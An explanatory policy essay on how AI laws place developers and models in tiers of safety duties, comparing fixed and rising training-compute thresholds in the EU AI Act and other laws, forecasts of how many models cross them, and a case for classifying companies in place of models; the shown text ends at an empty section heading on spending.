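# How actors should graduate between tiers of AI safety obligations

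## Tiers of AI obligations and what moves an actor between them

Several AI laws and proposed AI treaties put heavier safety duties on some actors than on others. A tier is a class of actors or models subject to the same duties. Typically, the lower tier covers many developers, who must keep or publish certain documents about their models. The upper tier covers a few, who must also test their models for dangerous abilities, report accidents and protect the models from theft. An actor graduates when it moves from a tier with lighter duties to one with heavier duties. Tier membership cannot stay fixed, because developers grow and the cost of building a model of a given ability falls from year to year, so a tiered law needs a rule for moving actors between tiers.

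The actors are companies and states. A company that trains or sells AI models answers to a regulator, which can fine it. A state has obligations to other states, mostly limited to those it has accepted by treaty. An AI agreement might require it to license its developers, report large computing clusters or admit inspectors. Companies can also reorganise to change what a regulator measures, which is much harder for a country. The AI tiers now in law apply to companies and their models. Most experience with tiered obligations for states comes from trade and environmental treaties.

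The word "graduation" comes from trade policy. Under the Generalized System of Preferences, a group of schemes dating from the 1970s, richer countries charge lower tariffs on imports from developing countries. A country graduates when the importing government decides that it has become too rich or too competitive to need the lower rate. The United Nations uses the same word when a country leaves its category of least developed countries. These countries lose a benefit, while an AI developer that graduates takes on a burden, but the effect on both is much the same. Growing past a certain point costs them money, so an actor close to that point has a reason to stop short of it.

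### Why duties come in tiers

The most obvious reason for tiers is that actors differ in the risk they pose. A model that can help someone break into a power company's network calls for more precaution than one that sorts holiday photographs, and a law that treated them alike would regulate the first too lightly or the second too heavily. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that duties should match the risk and stay within what an organisation has the resources to carry out. Two older American thresholds illustrate these limits, the first based on resources and the second on risk. Businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly gross revenue fall below a coverage line in the Fair Labor Standards Act and so avoid its record-keeping duties. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer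 scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, on the ground that the whole financial system depends on them.

Ability to pay matters separately from risk because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A thorough safety evaluation costs about the same whether the developer has fifty customers or fifty million. The European Union addressed a version of this problem in 2026, when it amended its 2024 AI Act. The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes firms that outgrow the legal definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise and immediately face the rules for large ones, though they have much the same trouble with paperwork as before. The amendments legally define these firms as "small mid-caps" and extend to them several of the concessions that smaller firms get, in effect adding a middle step between the two categories.

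The size of the regulator's staff also limits how many models it can examine closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, forecast how many models would exceed the EU's threshold at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Its estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range to guide hiring. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36. That is more than one person per model at the low end of the forecast and more than fifty models per person at the high end. A report by the group Pour Demain, discussed in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The amending regulation of 2026 includes only a non-binding recital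 that the Commission should give its AI Office adequate staff and money. If the staff does not grow, the regulator can examine each upper-tier model closely only if the tier contains fewer models.

These considerations can apply to different actors, since a small company can build a dangerous model and a very large one may train none. A legislator who cares mostly about sparing small firms will want to measure something about the firm, while one who cares mostly about misuse will want to measure something about the model. Much of the disagreement over graduation starts with this choice of what to measure, before anyone has proposed a threshold.

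### The five parts of a graduation rule

Any rule for graduation must specify what is measured, where the threshold is, who decides, how much notice the actor gets, and whether the actor can return to a lower tier.

The measure is the quantity on which an actor's tier depends. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidates for AI into four families:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
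- the cost of building the model, in money or in computation (SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million);
- properties of the finished model, such as its score on a test of finding flaws in software;
- the model's impact, such as its number of users (the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, draws a line at 45 million monthly users in the EU).

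They advise choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose, then asking when the quantity becomes known, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. For states, candidate measures include income per head, share of world trade and data centre capacity.

A threshold is the value of the measure at which the tier changes. Most risks rise gradually, but duties change at the threshold, so two nearly identical models can have very different duties. A threshold that triggers the whole cost of compliance at once is a notch, and notches give actors the strongest motive to stay just below them. Legislators can set a fixed threshold or a relative one, which is defined by its distance from the largest or most capable current models and moves as they do.

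An actor may declare its own tier, its tier may follow automatically from the measure, or an authority may designate it. Bommasani and colleagues warn against leaving the decision to the regulated company alone, citing an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge whether it applied to them. Most published nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell which of those companies were exempt and which were breaking the law. Self-declaration has a long history among states. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, announce for themselves that they are developing countries.

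The choice of measure largely determines how much notice an actor can get between learning that it will move up a tier and owing the heavier duties. A developer can estimate its computation while budgeting, so it can set up safety procedures before training starts. If the law counts users, the developer learns its tier only after release, which is too late to meet any duty about handling training data. Test results fall in between, because a model can be tested after it is trained but before it is released.

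Rules for moving down a tier matter because the reasons for a classification can lapse. A frontier model from 2024 is unremarkable two years later, companies shrink, and countries lose income. If actors can never leave the upper tier, it keeps growing until membership no longer distinguishes them from anyone else. But an exit that is too easy lets actors drop below the threshold for as long as it suits them.

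### Training compute

The measure that AI laws have used most is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. For a language model there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model that help process each piece of text), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, used in training. The 6 comes from the two steps of training. In the forward pass, the model processes a token, and each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations,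 or 4N. The two steps add up to 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

The word "active" matters in this definition because a dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. A mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, needs about a tenth of the compute that a dense model of the same size needs for the same text. A rule that counted total parameters would rank the two models equally.

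Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a useful example because Meta published the numbers needed for the calculation. Meta trained this dense model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula leaves out the operations that relate the tokens in a passage to one another, which grow with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues include these operations and report a total of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, with most of the training on passages of about 8,000 tokens and roughly 5 per cent on passages of 131,000. The simple formula's estimate is about 6 per cent lower.

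A second method estimates the figure without using the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the training run, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, which for language models is usually between 20 and 60 per cent. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak near 10^15 operations a second. If they ran at 40 per cent of peak, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as normal for a large run. A regulator can therefore check a developer's declared figure against the size of its cluster and the dates of its run. Where outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. A difference of that size would not change Llama's status under European law, but a model with an estimated 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP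 could fall on either side of the EU's threshold.

Deciding which compute to count is harder. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used in training, and its preamble includes activities meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute that directly changes the released model's parameters, which excludes abandoned experiments. They would also exclude synthetic data generation because a developer can reuse the data for other models, though they acknowledge that the preamble suggests counting it. Later preference training can change what a model can do in particular areas, but it uses so little compute that it will hardly ever push the model over a compute threshold. One round on Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training run.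 Training for step-by-step reasoning uses more compute, and accounted for about a fifth of the total for R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 or 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the estimate, which is about four times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The model is well below the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York, where the heaviest duties also depend on a revenue test. South Korea's threshold is also 10^26, set by an enforcement decree under its AI Basic Act. The Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems above that level to assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life and to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Because of this tenfold difference in thresholds, the same model is in the upper tier in the EU and the lower tier in California and South Korea.

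### The two levels of duty in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains two separate scales. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk for AI systems, meaning products with a particular use. Some uses are illegal, some are high-risk, some require disclosure, and the rest have no special rules. General-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build products on, have their own two-level scale. Every provider of such a model has a basic set of duties, and more if the model carries "systemic risk". The tier depends on the model, so one company can have heavier duties for its largest model and lighter ones for the rest.

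Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, lists the duties at both levels. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the lower level's duties if they publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Model with systemic risk |
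|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for regulators on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation of the model, with adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
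| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The systemic risks include cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Graduation adds more duties for an open-source developer than for others, because the developer loses its relief from existing duties just as the new ones begin. An American company with an open-source model goes from two of the duties in the table to all nine, while one with a closed model goes from five to nine.

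The Act places a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. Because the definition is relative to the leading models but the threshold is a fixed number, more models exceed the threshold without being near the most advanced as training runs grow. The Act therefore instructs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law.

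The European Parliament and Council's amendments of July 2026 left the two levels and the 10^25 presumption unchanged. Their main effect on timing was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. They did not delay the duties for providers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. According to the Commission, providers of the most advanced models already had to notify it and reduce systemic risks during that year, while its AI Office received information and held technical talks with them about their practices.

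The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, a provider that wrongly left its model in the lower tier faced little risk of a penalty. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million.

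How providers can show compliance is less settled than the penalties. They may rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, and those without a systemic-risk model may follow only the part that covers the basic duties. But following the code does not give a provider a presumption of compliance. Under the Act, that presumption comes from following harmonised standards, which the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission may adopt itself if such a request fails to produce a suitable standard. The timeline *AI Act* (2025), which the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, records that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models.

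## The case for a line in training compute, fixed or rising

Supporters of using training compute to trigger heavier duties make a practical argument for it and rarely claim that it measures danger. A regulator needs a number that is available before the model exists, that outsiders can check, and that rises with the model's cost and, roughly, its abilities. Compute meets these requirements tolerably well, and its supporters know of no other measure that does. They disagree about whether the legal threshold should stay fixed or rise as training runs grow.

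### What compute offers a regulator

Early knowledge matters most for dangers that nobody has seen yet. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written before the release of GPT-5, calls these "anticipated" risks. Its example is a future model that gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon, when models at the time offered little more than a web search. A regulator can catch such an ability when it first appears only if it knows before release which models to test. Training compute can be used to identify those models early. Erben and colleagues expect a developer to know a model's total training compute with high confidence by the time it commits the chips, up to two weeks before training starts.

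Compute use also leaves records outside the company. A cloud provider's ordinary billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which is enough to roughly estimate a training run's size without revealing anything about the model's design. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, adds that no developer can train a model without compute, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by substituting something else for compute. A company could make such a substitution if the law counted employees instead.

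A compute threshold spares small developers because reaching it is expensive. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, which a medium-sized company could afford but a student or university laboratory could not. They also report that a given amount of computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year. At that rate, the cost would fall below $3 million in three years, so a fixed line protects poorer developers less and less. A threshold in dollars would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments, and Erben and colleagues judge that the extra difficulty brings little benefit.

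The link between training compute and capability rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers have measured across many models. As compute, data and parameters grow together, a language model makes smaller errors when predicting the next token of unseen text. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models that show this trend clearly. Smaller errors tend to mean better average results across a wide range of tasks. Performance on any single task is much harder to predict, which matters to a regulator worried about a specific task such as designing toxins.

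Defenders of compute thresholds argue that this unpredictability supports their case. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the early, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and the ability then appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If abilities can appear without warning as models grow, the models that most need testing are those larger than any tested before. Some researchers reply that the underlying improvement is smooth and only looks sudden because all-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for nearly right answers. The article responds that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate because, for example, what matters about a self-driving car is whether it crashes.

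### Reasons to hold the line still and reasons to move it

A fixed line is easy to plan around. A company can decide in January to train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and know that the model will still be below 10^25 when it goes on sale in the autumn, whatever its rivals do in the meantime. Products built on a model can last for years, and Erben and colleagues accept that developers planning that far ahead need stable rules. A model above a fixed line also stays above it. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can do something dangerous, its developer owes the heavier duties until the number in the law changes.

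Those who want a rising line point to the regulator's limited capacity. As training runs grow, a fixed line eventually covers models that no expert finds worrying. *Transformer* proposes setting the line just above the current generation and testing every model that crosses it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the regulator would raise the line again before the next generation arrived. The upper tier would then contain only a few companies that can afford the work.

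Both camps are answering a question that the AI Act leaves open and that Erben and colleagues put to the legislator, which is what the threshold is for. If it is meant to show regulators what is coming, it should rise with the compute used to train the largest models. If it is meant to cover every model with a certain level of ability, it should fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. There are also reasons to raise it, since a regulator can examine only so many models and society may learn to defend itself against an ability that was alarming when it was new.

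Few specialists defend a compute threshold that never changes. When Bommasani and colleagues invited comments on a draft of their report for California, the respondents who wrote about thresholds disagreed sharply over compute but broadly agreed that a threshold has to adapt. Specialists mainly disagree about how often it should change, whether it should rise or fall, and whether changes should be made by formula or by decision.

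### How many models each kind of line would cover

The argument from capacity depends on numbers, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) supplied a forecast in April 2025. It first projects that the world's total supply of compute for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of the 3.4-fold growth in a detailed forecast, which gets three-quarters of the weight, and the 6.3-fold growth seen in the training of notable models between 2017 and 2023. The paper then assumes that training released models will take 40 per cent of the supply in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in the two years after that, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for customers.

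The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models with at least a tenth of the compute of the year's largest model consistently used roughly 90 per cent of the total, and models in the next tenfold band down used roughly 9 per cent. Kumar and Manning assumed this split would continue, let the largest model's own share vary between about 5 and 50 per cent, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median results. The rows for new models above the fixed lines come from subtracting each year's total from the next year's.

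| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP at year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| New models above 10^25 that year | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP at year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models above 10^26 that year | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| New models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

In 2028, 48 new models would exceed 10^25, about three times the 15 that the relative line would capture. The figure of 165 models above 10^25 is a running total of every model released up to then, so comparing it with one year's releases under the relative line would overstate how much that line reduces the regulator's work. More importantly, the number of new models captured each year hardly changes under the relative line, while the number above 10^25 more than doubles in three years.

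These medians have wide margins. The 90 per cent intervals for the end of 2028 run from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and from 45 to 148 above 10^26, and the yearly count under the relative line ranges from 6 to 35. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, their intervals contained every true count, but they had fitted the model to data from the same years, which weakens the check. They also warn that the forecast does not translate directly into the number of models under the AI Act. For example, it includes models sold only in China and leaves out companies that modify someone else's model heavily enough to take on duties of their own.

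A better check is to compare the forecast with a count of actual models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the database behind the forecast, lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thinks are below the line but cannot rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 models for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so a count of 33 in mid-2025 is about halfway between them, as expected. The forecast was therefore on track in its first months, though this is weak evidence about its accuracy for 2028.

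Epoch AI's list also shows that compute can be hard for outsiders to measure. Epoch rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision and 10 as speculative. Where developers had published too little, its staff often inferred a language model's compute from its test scores. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tried it on models with known totals. A regulator with the power to demand documents should do much better, but nobody else can yet say with confidence which models are in the EU's upper tier. About a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, made the 33 models, a wider group than the handful of giants that *Transformer* had in mind.

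A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for 2027 give 10 and 80. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But both project that the number of models above any fixed threshold will rise steeply, even in the scenario where investment in the largest computing clusters stops growing.

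Stan reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, or about two models for each person. A relative line would cover 15 new models that year, which leaves more than two people for each model. Close technical examination is feasible under the relative line but hard to imagine under the fixed one.

### A method for adjusting the EU's threshold

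Erben and colleagues argue for a training-compute threshold that rises over time and explain how a regulator could operate one. The regulator would first decide how many models belong in the upper tier. They propose the 10 to 20 most advanced, a range based on the number of leading laboratories and on how many models the regulator can examine. The regulator would then set the threshold at the amount of compute, in FLOP, that separates those models from the rest.

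A line that is right today will be too low in a few months, so the regulator must also allow for growth before the next review. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or by a factor of 2 to 2.2 every six months. A regulator that reviews the line every six months should therefore allow for a doubling. This makes the line too high at the start of each period. Suppose that 10^26 FLOP separates the top 20 models from the rest on 1 January, and the regulator sets the line at 2 × 10^26 to keep the tier small until July. A model trained in February with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would rank among the leaders but fall below the line.

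For the EU, they recommended immediately raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Kumar and Manning's median estimates are 7 models above 10^26 at the end of 2025, 24 at the end of 2026 and 47 at the end of 2027. On those figures, a tier meant for 10 to 20 models would have been the right size for much of 2026 but too large by the end of that year. A single increase would therefore work for only about a year, and a regulator that wants a small tier has to keep raising the threshold.

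Erben and colleagues compare three ways of updating the line. A formula could tie it to the frontier, for instance at one tenth of the largest known training run. The line would then keep pace with the industry without anyone having to decide on each change. But a developer could not know in advance where the line would be when its model was ready, because that would depend on what its competitors trained. A leading laboratory could influence the line through its disclosures, since announcing an enormous run would raise it above everyone else's models and the laboratory's own smaller ones. The formula also does not account for better algorithms, so the line would rise just as fast in a year when developers learned to get twice as much from the same compute.

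Periodic review, once or twice a year, would give officials time to consult experts and look at evidence of actual risk. But developers who know the date of the next review can time their projects and disclosures around it, and a breakthrough just after one review would go unaddressed until the next.

The remaining option is a standing expert body that watches the field continuously and moves the line when it sees reason to. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer it, because a permanent staff would build up the knowledge needed to judge how compute relates to capability at a given moment. But they also warn that developers could face new duties with little warning, that a laboratory could still time its disclosures to influence the experts, and that the body would need considerable resources. The need for resources is a serious problem in the EU, where the same small office would have to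 study the line, examine the models above it and enforce the law. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026.

The three methods can be combined, and the study's summary recommends reviews twice a year alongside the continuous watch. It also suggests that regulators could publish a non-binding projected range for the threshold, so that a company starting a six-month training run has some idea of what to expect. Its other suggestion is that a formula could follow the general trend in training compute, which would make it less sensitive to any single run.

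### An unchanged model that leaves the tier

A relative line can move a model into a lower tier while it is still on the market. Suppose the largest training run in the first year uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the law sets the line at one tenth of the largest run, or 5 × 10^25. A company releases model A, which was trained with 10^26 FLOP and so falls in the upper tier. In the second year the largest run is 4.5 times bigger, so the line rises to 2.25 × 10^26 and model A drops into the lower tier. Its parameters haven't changed, so if it could help someone write malware in the first year, it still can.

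Now suppose another company releases model B in the second year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.5, so model B matches model A with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 | 2.25 × 10^27 |
| Relative line, at one tenth | 5 × 10^25 | 2.25 × 10^26 |
| Model A (10^26) under the relative line | Upper tier | Lower tier |
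| Model A under a fixed line at 5 × 10^25 | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Model B (4 × 10^25) under the relative line | Not yet released | Lower tier |
| Model B under a fixed line at 5 × 10^25 | Not yet released | Lower tier |

The relative line stops covering model A for reasons unrelated to the model. The fixed line still covers it, as its supporters promise, but misses model B, which can do the same things but took less compute to train. That line would have had to fall to keep covering those capabilities.

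If the largest training run grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so under a one-tenth rule even the largest model in the world would leave the upper tier after that time on average. But growth comes in jumps. Before February 2025, the largest run in Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a one-tenth rule would have put the line at 5 × 10^24. Then xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. That one model would have raised the line ninefold, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024 and both at about 3.8 × 10^25, would have left the upper tier at once. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, only six are above the new line.

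Whether this is a defect depends on where the danger comes from. Kumar and Manning observe that a relative line makes sense if a model's risk lies partly in its being ahead of the others, and a fixed line if the risk comes from what a model of that size can do. The relative view has some merit, because by the time an ability is common, defenders have it too, and a regulator gains little from watching one of forty models that share it. But this argument is stronger for some abilities than for others. Widely available models can help find and repair the flaws that malware exploits, while nothing comparable protects a city against a new pathogen.

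A relative line can also set each model's tier permanently on the day of its release. Epoch AI does this in its database, where "frontier models" are those that were among the top five by training compute when they came out. Kumar and Manning describe a legal version in which the regulator bases a line on the largest existing model and applies it to everything trained in the next three months. Developers would then know the figure before they start, and model A would never leave the upper tier. The drawback is that the tier would still accumulate models, though more slowly than under a fixed line. On the median forecast, it would take in 60 models from 2025 to 2028, against 142 above a fixed line at 10^25.

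### The weakening link between compute and capability

Both camps assume that compute says something useful about capability. Three developments make this less true than it was when legislators chose their numbers.

Algorithmic progress is the oldest of them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25, the EU's threshold, about two and a half years later, and less after that. The estimate is uncertain because, as Erben and colleagues point out, measuring efficiency at the largest scales would require prohibitively expensive experiments.

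Post-training covers everything a developer does to improve a model after the main training run on general text, such as training it on worked solutions or teaching it to use software tools. The article reports that many of these techniques improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute. A twentyfold gain is larger than the gap between the European and Californian thresholds, but the training that produced it would add little to the compute counted towards either.

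The third is inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers a request. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model that did better on hard problems by working through long chains of reasoning before answering. A developer can therefore use less compute in training and more on each answer, and end up with an equally capable product. Erben and colleagues leave inference compute out of the threshold because customers largely choose how much to use, and count it only where a developer uses it during training. This keeps the rule workable but leaves part of what makes these models capable unmeasured.

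Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, went furthest, arguing that training-compute thresholds could fail just as the risks increased. He argued that the returns to pretraining, the main training run on general text, were shrinking because good text was running out. He cited an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens in the world, of which leading models already used around 15 trillion. If progress came from reasoning techniques from then on, many more companies could produce leading models, and a law that identifies them by the size of their training runs would miss them. Writing in early 2025, he acknowledged that others disagreed about the slowdown. His legal point does not depend on pretraining gains stopping entirely, because a threshold becomes less accurate as soon as a large share of progress comes from somewhere else.

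These developments weaken the case for a fixed line more than the case for a relative one. A fixed line works only if a given number of FLOP yields roughly the same ability from year to year, and algorithmic progress alone is enough to prevent that. A relative line requires only that the largest current models also be the most capable, and a better algorithm that every developer adopts doesn't change the ranking. Erben and colleagues add that developers have tended to use their efficiency gains to train still larger models. The evidence from reasoning models is mixed. Epoch AI declined to infer their compute from their test scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold for them. But it still placed o1 and o3 above 10^25 FLOP, because it thought OpenAI had probably built them on models at least as capable as GPT-4o.

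Post-training and inference are a greater threat to the relative line, because companies differ in how well they use them, so the ranking can change. Erben and colleagues concede that every kind of compute threshold would become useless if developers stopped training larger base models and only improved old ones, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. They took more seriously the possibility that algorithms would improve faster than training runs grow. A regulator would then have to lower the line and add a condition, such as a release date, to avoid covering hundreds of old models.

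A general compute line, wherever it is set, also misses specialised models, which can be dangerous yet need very little compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design program that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic ones instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, addressed this by setting a line of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general line.

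### The reply that the line is only a first filter

Defenders of compute grant most of this but answer that the critics misunderstand what the threshold is for. In the scheme that *Transformer* describes, crossing the line only means that a model must be tested for dangerous capabilities, and any restrictions depend on the results. Testing every new model instead would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of harmless software and would ruin many start-ups. Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical but reach nearly the same conclusion. They advise against using compute alone and think it works best as a cheap initial screen.

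This answers half of the objection. It shows that little harm is done when a filter puts a large but harmless model through unnecessary tests. But a filter can also miss a small, dangerous model, which then never gets tested, and algorithmic progress and post-training both make that mistake more common. *Transformer* admits that a compute filter would miss some dangerous models and considers this an acceptable tradeoff. It also mentions a partial remedy in drafts of SB 1047, a clause extending the duties to any model about as capable as those above the line, which it calls "a bit of a fudge". Erben and colleagues rely on the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. Both remedies require someone to notice the small model first, which takes up the time of the same scarce staff the filter was meant to save.

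The reply also describes a lighter law than the AI Act in force in Europe, under which crossing 10^25 FLOP normally triggers all the upper-tier duties at once, not just testing. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because it is the only sharp cut-off an overstretched regulator has.

A rising line suits the duty to test a model before release, but the duties that continue after release call for a line that keeps covering a model once it applies. The test happens once, so if the line later rises above a model that passed, the result is still on file and little is lost. Protecting a model's parameters from theft and reporting accidents are useful only while they continue, and they are needed for as long as people use the model. None of the laws with a compute threshold divides its duties in this way.

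## The case for classifying developers instead of models

Under a compute threshold, a company's duties depend on which models it has trained. An entity-based trigger instead assigns duties by features of the company itself, such as its revenue or research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. They want a safety law for advanced AI to cover the large companies at the front of the field, which they estimate number five to ten in the United States. The law would apply to those companies' risky activities as a whole.

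### From the model to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that training compute is only weakly linked to capability. Many people expected OpenAI's next leading model after GPT-4 to be much larger, but in September 2024 the company released a reasoning model, o1, along with o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. A 10^26 threshold would probably have missed both mini models, which had skills useful for cyberattacks, even though one of the world's best-known AI companies made them.

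Legislators also have to define training compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that to get harder. If a model keeps learning after release and the law counts all the compute used to run it, nearly every popular model will eventually cross the threshold. A developer could also use a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then train a small model on that design. The small model would fall below the threshold even though it owes its abilities to a regulated one. States might settle these questions differently, which could put the same model in the upper tier in one state and the lower tier in another. A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would avoid the need to count compute, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

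Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a law that examines models one at a time would miss risks that no single model carries. A company might guard a valuable training method poorly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system. Or it might have two models, a capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might be tolerable alone, but together they could be a serious threat.

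Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a drug, because attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it and the developer has to keep watching for them. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so American law regulates drugs product by product. A bank's sound product can quickly become unsound if the bank's internal controls fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution.

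Regulating the company also removes the need to define a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine models, so a law that requires a report on each new one must specify how large a change makes a model new. Under the entity-based approach, a company could instead report at fixed intervals on new capabilities in anything it is training or running, and report major decisions in between.

### Spending as the measure

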